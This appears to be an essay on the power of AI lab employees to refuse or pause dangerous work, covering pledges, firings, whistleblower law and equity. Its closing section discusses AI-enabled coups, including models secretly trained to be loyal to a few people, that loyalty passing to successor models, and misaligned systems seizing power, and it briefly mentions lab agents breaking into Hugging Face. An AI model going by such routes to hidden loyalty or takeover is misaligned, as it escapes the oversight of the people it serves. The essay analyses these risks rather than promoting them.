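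Requiring N signatures at every lab reassures signatories that no rival will race ahead, but it lets the least willing workforce block the plan. If each of seven labs had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, there would be only a 21% chance that all seven would. The plan could leave out the most reluctant labs, but one reader estimated that the developers least likely to cooperate were two to five months behind the leader, so they could overtake it during a year-long stoppage. Small labs might also be unable to meet a fixed N. If N were 100, a lab with 50 researchers could never reach it.

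Another version, called a dominant assurance contract, pays people who sign if the pledge misses its target. One suggestion for AI engineers was that nobody would have to quit unless 90% of them signed, and that each signatory would get $500 if fewer did. The payment removes a reason to wait, but $500 is little compared with a lab salary, and the payment could attract people who expect the pledge to fail.

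Neither version forces anybody to walk out once the target is reached, so the hold-out arithmetic still applies. Earlier promises are also a reason for caution. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the researcher Alex Turner recalls that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of killer robots. Dean publicly backed Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon in 2026, but Turner does not think he used his influence to stop Google's own military deal, as Turner had asked him to. The pledge was unconditional and did not specify what signatories should do if their employer signed a contract they disliked. A clear trigger and a named action would at least make a broken promise easier to recognise.

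Lab staff have made no publicly known conditional pledge to stop work. The OpenAI letter of 2023 came close, but it did not commit its signatories to leave. The London union ballot is similar in that a majority of those voting would give the union the right to negotiate for all 1,200 employees, including those who did not vote. Olson thought unions generally needed compulsory membership to survive. Winning the right to negotiate would not make membership compulsory or oblige anyone to join a strike.

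A conditional pledge might appeal to researchers who worry about AI but would not quit alone. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the alternative, which the writer Scott Alexander named "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Alexander fears that if concerned people leave without any matching step by others, the race will continue with fewer of them inside the labs. Mowshowitz thinks that quitting and raising the alarm plainly works. Alexander's objection would be much weaker under a conditional pledge, because nobody would have to stop until enough colleagues and competitors' employees had agreed to stop too.

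### Staff at rival labs

Researchers often move between the labs. Axios reported that Noam Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google within a month, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic, and that the companies hire from the same small pool. A researcher who expects an offer from a competitor has less to fear from threatening to leave. But a leader facing a walkout can also recruit replacements from rival labs.

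Strikers who object to one company's conduct can punish it and keep working by moving to a better-behaved competitor. Moving achieves little if they want the whole industry to slow down, because they would soon be improving another company's models.

Employees' ability to change labs can even discourage a leader from pausing. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* points out that researchers who dislike a pause may leave and speed up a rival's work. It recommends that labs plan ways to keep these employees content during a pause. Staff who want to keep building therefore also have leverage, since competitors are eager to hire them.

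If employees at each lab refused to do the disputed work, a leader could neither hand it to recruits from a rival nor argue that a rival would do it anyway. The July 2026 petition, Pacing the Frontier, asked for much less, but the researcher John Schulman said he signed it partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that people know others share their view and know that the others know it too. It can lower people's thresholds for joining a refusal before anyone has to risk a job.

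Companies face the same difficulty with one another. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that no lab answered a public call for a six-month pause in training because none could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic's conditions for a joint pause include that several leading labs in more than one country stop on the same terms and that each can verify that the others have stopped. It also wants rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

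Employees would need answers to the same questions, but they have an advantage over their companies because each of them can see whether nearby colleagues have stopped work. They cannot see whether their counterparts at a rival lab have left agents running, and a walkout that left the agents running would be hard to distinguish from one that stopped them too.

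## Dismissal, exposure and legal protection

An employee who leaks information, signs a letter or refuses work has to judge whether the leader will find out who did it and what the leader can lawfully do in response. The leader is more likely to find out in a small lab. The law gives some protection to people who report a danger, but far less to people who refuse to work on it.

### Tracing a leak in a small staff

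If somebody leaks a fact that k people knew, and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 1/k chance of being the source. That chance is 0.5% if 200 people at a large lab had seen a worrying test result, and 12.5% if eight people at a lab of 40 had seen it.

Any further clue does more to identify the source in the smaller group. Suppose a manager learns that one member of the group once met the reporter, and that a leaker is nine times as likely as a colleague to have done so. In a group of k people, the chance that this person is the source becomes 9/(9 + k − 1), which is about 4% in the group of 200 and 56% in the group of eight.

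Being part of a large group gives less protection to someone who leaks a document if the lab marks its copies. Varying the wording in three places, with two options in each, is enough to give eight readers different copies, and eight places are enough for 200 readers. People who refuse a task cannot stay anonymous in a group of any size, because the manager knows who refused.

On the other hand, a lab loses more when it dismisses one of only a few experts. Suppose a leader dismisses a suspect when the chance of guilt, multiplied by the benefit of stopping the leaks, exceeds the harm from losing that person. Going from 200 suspects to eight makes each suspect 25 times as likely to be guilty, so the leader will become more cautious only if the harm from losing someone rises more than 25-fold. That could happen if the suspect runs a stage of training that nobody else understands. But if AI agents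 can run that stage, the suspect is easy to replace as well as to identify.

Labs seem to be somewhat more tolerant of their researchers because researchers are scarce. Curi reports that the labs let their researchers post fairly freely on X, even to attack rivals, and counts this among the perks of a tight job market.

### Google's dismissals

In November 2019 Google dismissed Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman, who had been active in staff protests, including a campaign against the company's work for US Customs and Border Protection. Google accused them of repeatedly looking up or sharing internal information they did not need for their jobs. They said the company was punishing them for organising. The next month Google dismissed Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer who had created a browser notice reminding colleagues of their right to organise. The company said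 she had misused a security tool.

In 2020, prosecutors at the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces US labour law, accused Google of illegally dismissing Berland and Spiers. They took up the other three cases in 2021. Google then settled privately with the former employees, so no judge decided whether the dismissals were lawful.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper that criticised large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, protested, and Google dismissed her in February 2021, alleging that she had moved confidential files outside the company. Mitchell later said she had been terrified that she would never work in technology again, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower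 Protections* (2025). She found other work, as have many well-known AI dissenters.

In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices in New York and California over its cloud contract with Israel. It said all of them had personally taken part in disrupting the workplace. The organisers said some had only been bystanders and complained to the labour board, but no ruling has been widely reported. People who did occupy an office would have a weak case, because the Supreme Court held in 1939 that employers could dismiss workers for sit-down strikes like the one car workers held at General Motors in 1936 and 1937.

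### OpenAI's dismissals

OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. By his account, he had shown three outside researchers a document on preparing for advanced AI, after removing the sensitive parts, as colleagues often did. He had earlier sent directors a memo criticising the company's security, and he said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

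In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni became public on 1 October. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and described their dismissals on X.

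| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and shared no company secrets |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and opened one sensitive email by accident, which she reported within minutes |

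Korbak said that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. They argued that the article had harmed their efforts to agree with other companies on limits for such models. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never asked them about one.

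OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. In a statement reported by Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors and setting clear rules for working with them.

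Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published what the three did. It may have had good reasons, including protecting the privacy of the people involved. But because it has not named a forbidden act that the remaining staff could avoid, their safest course is to avoid outside evaluators altogether. The letter describes former colleagues as "afraid to speak", and Wang warned on X that anyone who raised concerns could be next (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

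The three have an interest in presenting their dismissals as a threat to everyone, and nobody has measured their effect. Some dissent continued, with insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic still telling reporters anonymously about their worries in late November 2026.

The companies in these cases usually cited mishandled information or misconduct, while the employees said the reason was their dissent. Both explanations can be true, because safety researchers handle secrets every day and often need to talk to outsiders, so an employer looking for a breach has a good chance of finding one. The three OpenAI researchers had rare skills, yet the company dismissed them in the middle of a safety crisis. Rare skills may protect people less when their work makes a model safer than when it makes the model more capable.

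### Protection for acting together

Most US employers can dismiss people for almost any reason, so dissenters are protected only by specific legal exceptions. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 provides one for employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied it to seven men who had walked out of a freezing machine shop.

The Act does not protect supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to assign, discipline or direct other employees. The courts also exclude managers who help to make company policy. An employee who complains alone is usually not protected unless they are speaking for colleagues or trying to get them to act.

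Legal protection also depends on the purpose of a protest. Complaints about pay, hours or a colleague's dismissal clearly concern employees as employees, but an objection to how customers will use a model may not. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. A lab could make the same argument against employees who call its model reckless. They might answer that a dangerous model threatens them too, or that they object to being made to build it, but courts have not settled whether either answer is enough.

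Employees can also lose legal protection because of how they protest. They are allowed to strike, but the labour board has generally treated refusing part of a job while drawing full pay as an unprotected partial strike. The "research strike" that DeepMind's London organisers proposed would probably be unprotected under American law, because staff would withhold only their most valuable work.

### Protection for reporting a danger

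California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written for frontier labs. According to the text published by FindLaw, it bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

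Under SB 53, covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear who fits this description. It adds that every employee is protected when reporting a breach of SB 53, so being a covered employee matters when no law has been broken.

Early drafts of the bill also covered contractors and board members. San Francisco Public Press found that legislators removed both groups in the first days of September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying that broad protection could expose trade secrets and encourage unfair accusations. These concerns are reasonable for disclosures to the press but weaker for confidential reports to an attorney general.

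SB 53 covers foreseeable risks, and an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. San Francisco Public Press's conclusion that the law gives almost no protection to people who warn before harm occurs therefore seems too pessimistic, as does one campaigner's remark that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". The law's list of incidents that have already caused harm mainly determines whose job qualifies. The larger gaps are that the law leaves out people outside safety roles and dangers below the threshold. It also excludes catastrophic harm from lawful federal activity, which makes it less useful to staff worried about military contracts.

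California law requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. In a small lab, a manager may soon work out who wrote one. If six people are responsible for assessing a risk, the manager has only six people to consider.

SB 53 may not last in its present form. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his attorney general to challenge state AI laws, and a draft Senate bill would override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026).

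The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list the Act among enacted laws.

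The US Senate bill would cover all current and former employees and contractors. They could report a violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Someone dismissed for reporting could get their job back with double the lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to the phrase "to appropriately respond", because an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence.

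SB 53 and the federal bill both protect reports to officials and superiors, but neither lists evaluators such as METR as recipients. Korbak's and Balesni's conversations with outside organisations would therefore probably not have been protected under either, whatever they contained.

European rules also centre on reporting. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, including, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. That Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a warning about a risk the developer has neglected can often count as a report of a breach. British rules, in force since 1999, protect workers who report a likely danger to someone's health or safety even if no law has been broken, provided they reasonably believe that the danger is likely and that reporting it is in the public interest.

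### Protection for refusing the work

Legislators have some reason to treat refusal differently from reporting. An employee who reports a concern leaves the decision to a manager or regulator, whereas one who refuses can hold up a project on their own judgement, which may be wrong. But a manager or regulator may not answer a report about a training run until the run has finished.

The federal bill has no clause on refusal. Gitau and colleagues point out that federal civil servants already have some protection if they refuse an order that would break the law, and Gitau and colleagues want the same for AI staff. Their amendment would still not protect an employee who refuses a lawful order because carrying it out could be catastrophic.

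| Law | Reporting a danger when no law has been broken | Refusing dangerous but lawful work |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety staff only, for catastrophic risks | No |
| New York | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, on the same condition |
| Proposed federal act | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | No |
| EU directive | Generally no | No |
| Britain | Yes, if health or safety is likely to be at risk | Only if the danger is serious and imminent |

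California's labour code protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. But a state appeals court held in 2019 that the employee must show that the act would have been illegal, whereas someone who reports a violation needs only reasonable cause to believe there was one. An engineer who misreads the law in good faith could therefore be protected from dismissal for reporting a project but not for refusing to work on it.

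New York's law is the most favourable of these places. It protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In Britain, an employee may take appropriate steps to protect other people from serious and imminent danger. An appeal tribunal once applied this rule to a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. The dangers of a training run are much harder to call imminent when they might appear months later, after a release.

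### A team lead who refuses to start a training run

Suppose a lab in San Francisco has 40 employees. A team lead refuses to start a training run because she thinks the model could help people make biological weapons and the safety tests are unfinished. The chief executive fires her.

If a lab employee assigns work to five colleagues and can discipline them, she is a supervisor, and federal labour law does not protect her. If her team consists of AI agents, she may not be a supervisor, because the definition concerns authority over other employees. The lab could still argue that she is a manager if she helps to set its research policy, as many people at a lab with 40 staff might.

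Even if she counts as an ordinary employee, her claim is weaker because she acted alone. She would have a better claim if several researchers had refused with her, but they would have to connect the dispute to their working conditions and explain why refusing to work on one run while drawing full pay was not a partial strike.

Her best argument may be that the run would violate the lab's own safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, and it defines "large" by revenue, so a lab of 40 people could qualify. If the framework requires tests to be finished before a run of this size, starting without them would break the law, and California's labour code would protect her refusal. If the framework leaves the timing of tests to the chief executive, she probably has no such protection.

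An employee would be safer if she had reported the danger in writing before refusing. SB 53 would protect the report if her job includes managing such risks. If she showed that the report contributed to her dismissal, the lab would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The lab would argue that she had disobeyed an instruction, so refusing might weaken the protection she had gained by reporting.

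The same refusal would be easier to defend in New York if a court accepted that her fear was reasonable and the danger specific enough. In either state, a court might eventually restore her job, her lost pay and perhaps some of the shares she lost when she was dismissed. That would not stop the run, because a colleague with the right credentials could start it the same afternoon.

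## Equity as a reason to stay silent

The team lead who refuses to start the training run also risks her shares, which may be worth far more than her salary. *The Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Equity, meaning shares or rights to acquire them, can discourage dissent in three ways. People who leave lose any shares they have not yet earned. The company may prevent them from selling the shares they have earned, or take those shares back. A successful protest may also lower the value of the protesters' own equity.

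### Shares that employees have not yet earned

A lab usually promises a new employee a block of shares and hands them over in instalments, a process called vesting. In the usual Silicon Valley arrangement, the employee gets nothing for a year, then a quarter of the shares, then the rest in small amounts over three more years. Suppose a researcher joins with a grant worth $8 million. If she leaves after 18 months, she keeps $3 million and gives up $5 million. If the share price has quadrupled by then, the shares she gives up are worth $20 million.

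Labs have shortened the initial wait for shares. It was six months at Anthropic when Jacob Coxon resigned, and OpenAI dropped its six-month wait in December 2025. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, an executive told staff that the change should let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived. But companies make further grants to employees they value, so those employees nearly always have equity left to lose.

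A rival lab can replace the lost shares with a new grant, as Microsoft was apparently prepared to do for OpenAI's staff in 2023, but a university or nonprofit usually can't. Vesting therefore deters employees from leaving the industry in protest more than it deters them from moving to a rival lab. It also makes a threat to resign less believable, because the leader can look up what each person would forfeit. Dismissal stops vesting too, so employees who refuse a task risk losing their unvested shares as well as their salaries.

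A leader can also raise the cost of leaving during a dispute. After selling their company to Google in 2014, DeepMind's founders worried about what Google would do with their inventions, and in 2017 they tried to break away. Google responded by raising the salaries and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed, according to a *New York Times* account quoted by Lovely.

DeepMind's founders may not have stayed at Google in 2017 for the money. In 2014 they rejected an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much, because Mark Zuckerberg would not guarantee them an independent ethics board. They also had other reasons to stay, since Google owned their technology and supplied their computing power. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that DeepMind's leaders kept negotiating for more independence until Google ended the talks in 2021. The pay rises may have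 had more effect on the staff, whose departure would have given the founders something to bargain with.

### Shares that employees own but cannot sell

An employee of a private company may own millions of dollars in vested shares but have little money to live on. Before Anthropic listed its shares, it warned that any sale without its approval would be void, according to *Anthropic IPO*, a page by Forge, which arranges trades in private shares. According to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), Anthropic was unlikely to enforce this widely because the legal trouble could delay its listing. Even so, an employee who sold without permission would have risked what was probably their largest asset.

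The main alternative was a tender offer, in which the company decides when employees can sell, how much and at what price. OpenAI arranged sales worth $1.5 billion in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025. In August 2026 it bought back about $7 billion of shares itself, at a company valuation of $852 billion, according to a Chinese financial news report, 智通财经's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

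About 600 people took part in the October 2025 sale. About 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others averaged $8.3 million, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 36氪. Only people who had held their shares for two years could sell. OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023, so most of those working there at the time of the sale could not sell any shares.

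Early in 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees with at least a year's service sell shares, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. They sold less than investors wanted to buy, perhaps because they expected a better price once the company listed. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported that by July, trades between private investors implied a value of $1.2 trillion and almost nobody was willing to sell. People who turned down millions of dollars were presumably not short of money, but by waiting they tied more of their wealth to a successful listing, which a public quarrel over safety could have spoiled.

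Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Existing holders sold only about 24 million of the 980 million shares in the initial offering, according to Anthropic (2026). Most employees are under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell shares for a set period after a listing. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders (until 17 May 2027) and up to 365 days for the founders. Both periods could end earlier, depending on when Anthropic publishes its results.

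Anthropic's staff could sell a small part of their shares on the first day of trading. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) found that officers, current and former employees and consultants, and directors who are not founders could together sell up to 315 million shares that day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the filing capped these sales at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. Other restricted shares can be sold in batches from 15 December, but some of these belong to Anthropic's business partners. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

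Even then, employees will not be entirely free to sell. Cooley's *Shares eligible for future sale*, a law firm's model text for companies going public, makes sales subject to the company's insider-trading policy and to lock-ups. An employee who learns that an important model has failed a safety test may know something that would move the share price. If so, she cannot lawfully sell her shares and then tell the public. The people best placed to raise an alarm may therefore have to do so while still holding their shares.

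Anthropic has considered requiring all its employees to sell their stock through trading plans that fix the dates and amounts in advance, according to Reuters' *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Such a plan could help a dissenter, because sales arranged before she knew of a danger could continue after she learned of it. But if she then decided to speak out, she could not speed up the sales.

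The listing also gives staff a legal protection they lacked before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that a model was safe while hiding failed tests, an employee who reported this might be protected even if she had no claim under California's AI law. The Act would not help her if the company disclosed the danger and went ahead.

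### OpenAI's exit agreements

Some contracts include a clawback, which lets a company take back pay or shares that an employee has already earned. OpenAI threatened former employees with clawbacks to keep them quiet.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He later said he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the exit agreement OpenAI gave him, although he expected to lose his vested equity as a result, which he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

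On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox. It barred former employees for life from criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity. Kokotajlo had not signed, so he was free to say what he had given up.

Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI similar powers and that Altman had signed. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but the threat to take back equity was part of the company's ordinary paperwork.

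The documents also showed that OpenAI had told at least one departing employee that people who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers. The shares had no public market, so someone excluded from these sales could own equity but be unable to sell it. CNBC reported in June 2024 that former employees had been able to sell at most $2 million of shares in some earlier offers, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI then said that both groups would have the same limit.

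On 23 May, six days after the first Vox article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the company had promised not to criticize them in return. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained such bans, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

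OpenAI gave in quickly, presumably because the threat worked only while few people knew about it. A lab that pays its staff largely in equity cannot easily recruit people who think it might cancel that equity. Twelve days after the company released its former employees from their agreements, 11 current and former OpenAI staff signed an open letter defending the right to warn the public about AI risks. Some of them might have spoken out anyway, since several safety researchers had just left the company. But the timing suggests the agreements had kept at least a few people quiet.

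OpenAI did not have to carry out the threat for it to have this effect. A departing employee with most of her savings in OpenAI could not know whether the company was bluffing, and she stood to lose a great deal if it was not.

### When a protest lowers the share price

Dissent can cost employees money even if they keep all their shares. If staff force a lab to delay a profitable model, investors may decide that the company is worth less, and the staff's shares will lose value.

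The size of the loss depends on how many people share the equity. Suppose employees hold 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, and the decision they want would reduce its value by 20%. Suppose also that each person who joins the protest raises its chance of success by the same amount, which is 1/5,000 in a staff of 5,000 and 1/50 in a staff of 50.

| | Staff of 5,000 | Staff of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average holding | $20 million | $2 billion |
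| Average loss if the protest succeeds | $4 million | $400 million |
| Expected loss from deciding to join | $800 | $8 million |

An employee of the larger lab can practically ignore how her own decision affects the value of her shares. At the smaller lab, each person's expected loss from taking part is 10,000 times as large, because each has 100 times as much to lose and is 100 times as likely to change the outcome. That higher likelihood also makes taking part more worthwhile for someone who wants to prevent harm, so the increase that matters is the 100-fold rise in what each person would lose if the effort succeeded.

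Colleagues also have more reason to object to a refusal. If one engineer at the smaller lab stopped a release, she would cost each of the other 49 an average of $400 million. They might put more pressure on her than the chief executive does.

On the other hand, someone with $2 billion may hardly notice losing $400 million. A drop from $20 million to $16 million is also a loss of a fifth, but it is probably more likely to change someone's plans. The $400 million would matter more to people who compare themselves with other billionaires or who intend to spend the money on a cause.

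Employees at a small lab might own less than 10% of it. If AI agents could do most of their work, the employees would have less power to demand shares, and the founders and investors might keep the difference. If the smaller lab's 50 remaining employees together owned only 0.1% of it, they would average $20 million each, the same average as the staff of 5,000.

Anthropic's filings suggest that the 10% in the example is not unreasonably high. If the first-day limit of 315 million shares was a tenth of what the group held, the group had about 3.15 billion shares, including shares it may receive later. At $87.64, the closing price on 23 November, those shares were worth about $276 billion, or about $52 million for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. The average overstates what a typical employee has, because the group includes executives and people who have left, and holders of options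 must still pay for their shares.

Owning shares can also give employees a reason to object to a release, since a disaster might ruin the company. But a shareholder's interest in safety is limited. Suppose releasing a model has a 10% chance of making the company worthless, and delaying it would certainly reduce the company's value by 20%. The release would cost shareholders 10% on average, so an employee who thought only about her shares would prefer to release the model, no matter how many people outside the company a disaster would hurt.

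Staff can learn little from the share price about what dissent costs. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, ended their first day at $97.17 and fell another 8.5% on the second, according to Canelakes. When the price moves that much, an employee and her colleagues can't easily tell how much a critical post contributed. It would be easier to blame a fall on a protest that stopped a major release.

### Evidence on stock options and whistleblowing

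The closest research comes from accounting. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016) found that companies accused of misreporting their finances granted ordinary employees more stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) during the misreporting than similar companies did. Among the accused companies, those that granted more of these options were also less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

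Both results fit the idea that companies use equity to buy silence, but neither proves it. A fast-growing company may grant many options, attract optimistic employees and be tempted to exaggerate its profits, all without intending to silence anyone. Some companies may also have had no whistleblowers because their misreporting was less serious or harder to see.

Options also lose a larger fraction of their value than shares do when bad news lowers the share price. If an employee can buy a share for $80 when the market price is $100, she would gain $20 by using the option that day. A 20% fall in the share price would wipe out that gain, whereas someone who owned the share would lose only a fifth of its value. Lab employees who hold mainly shares may therefore feel less pressure to stay silent than the people in the study. But many have much more money at stake, and a researcher who fears a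 new model often cannot point to a broken law, as an accountant who finds false figures usually can.

### Employees who can afford to quit

Equity can also make people financially independent. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out about $14 billion. OpenAI's August buyback added about $7 billion. A typical seller in October 2025 received $8.3 million. If tax took 40%, that would leave about $5 million, enough to live on $150,000 a year for more than 30 years. Someone with that much money could refuse an order without worrying about rent, school fees or a lawyer's bill.

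Employers therefore take a risk when they let staff sell shares. 36氪 argues that OpenAI allowed large sales partly to stop companies such as Meta from hiring away its researchers, although founders traditionally worry that employees who become rich early will work less hard. A tender offer might keep people who would have left for more money while making it easier for others to leave on principle. Caps on sales and waiting periods limit how much easier it becomes to leave on principle, because they keep much of the staff's wealth in the company.

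There is little evidence that rich employees dissent more, and the two cases here are far too few to settle the question. Kokotajlo refused to sign when most of his family's wealth was at stake, so he did not need financial independence first. Coxon had no vested Anthropic shares to protect, which fits the view that equity keeps people quiet, though he also gave up whatever he would have earned by staying.

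Anthropic's lock-up could be a better test. If locked shares have been keeping worried employees quiet, more of them should resign or criticise the company after spring 2027, when many will be able to sell at about the same time. Some will leave because they can afford to retire, so what people do after leaving will be more informative than the number of resignations.

Some employees have already promised to give away much of their wealth. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share-donation programme, according to Canelakes. The company matches share pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic would add roughly $53 billion. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, though Anthropic describes their pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable"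 expressions of intent.

An employee who has pledged her shares to charity has less personal reason to protect their price, but she may want to protect it for the charities' sake. If she pledges $10 million and the company adds $30 million, a 20% fall in the share price costs her chosen causes $8 million. Some of the most effective health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, and at that rate $8 million would save 1,600 lives. A generous person could therefore conclude that keeping quiet is the ethical choice.

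That argument fails if she believes that AI could kill everyone. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of human extinction by one in five million saves 1,600 lives in expectation. An employee who thought her protest would reduce the chance by more than that should speak out, even if the charities lose money as a result. People who are less sure that a protest would do any good might still prefer the certain benefit of a donation.

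## Whether refusal by AI systems could replace refusal by staff

AI agents own no shares and have no careers to protect, so they might refuse seriously harmful orders where employees would stay silent, if developers trained them to. Anthropic has adopted a version of this idea for its Claude models, out of concern that automation will let leaders abuse power without other people's help.

### Why abuses of power have needed many people

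When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the parliament. Many of them held back, and legislators voted the decree down within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to the reluctance of soldiers and police. The many-hands argument generalises from such cases, holding that a leader who wants to seize or abuse power has needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse, and that AI workers would remove that need.

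*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, starts its argument from the premise that even dictators depend on other people to fight, administer and produce. That is true, but a leader can often replace the few who refuse. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors arrested him, and the troops went in under other officers. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces did not intervene.

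Their next premise is that AI could do these people's work. Machines are a long way from replacing a whole army, so soldiers may keep their veto for years. But a lab's work happens mostly on computers, and agents already do part of it. Today, a chief executive who wanted to hide a failed safety test from the board would need testers to keep quiet and engineers to alter the records. If agents ran the tests and kept the records, the chief executive might not need any employee's help.

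The argument also assumes that the AI would obey a small group. A leader could openly demand loyal systems, or somebody with access to training could secretly make a model loyal to them, and the model might pass this loyalty on when it helped to train its successors. But labs cannot yet guarantee that their models will obey. One reader of the coup report pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. The reader thought this would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power themselves. This risk might deter careful plotters, but it makes reckless ones even more dangerous.

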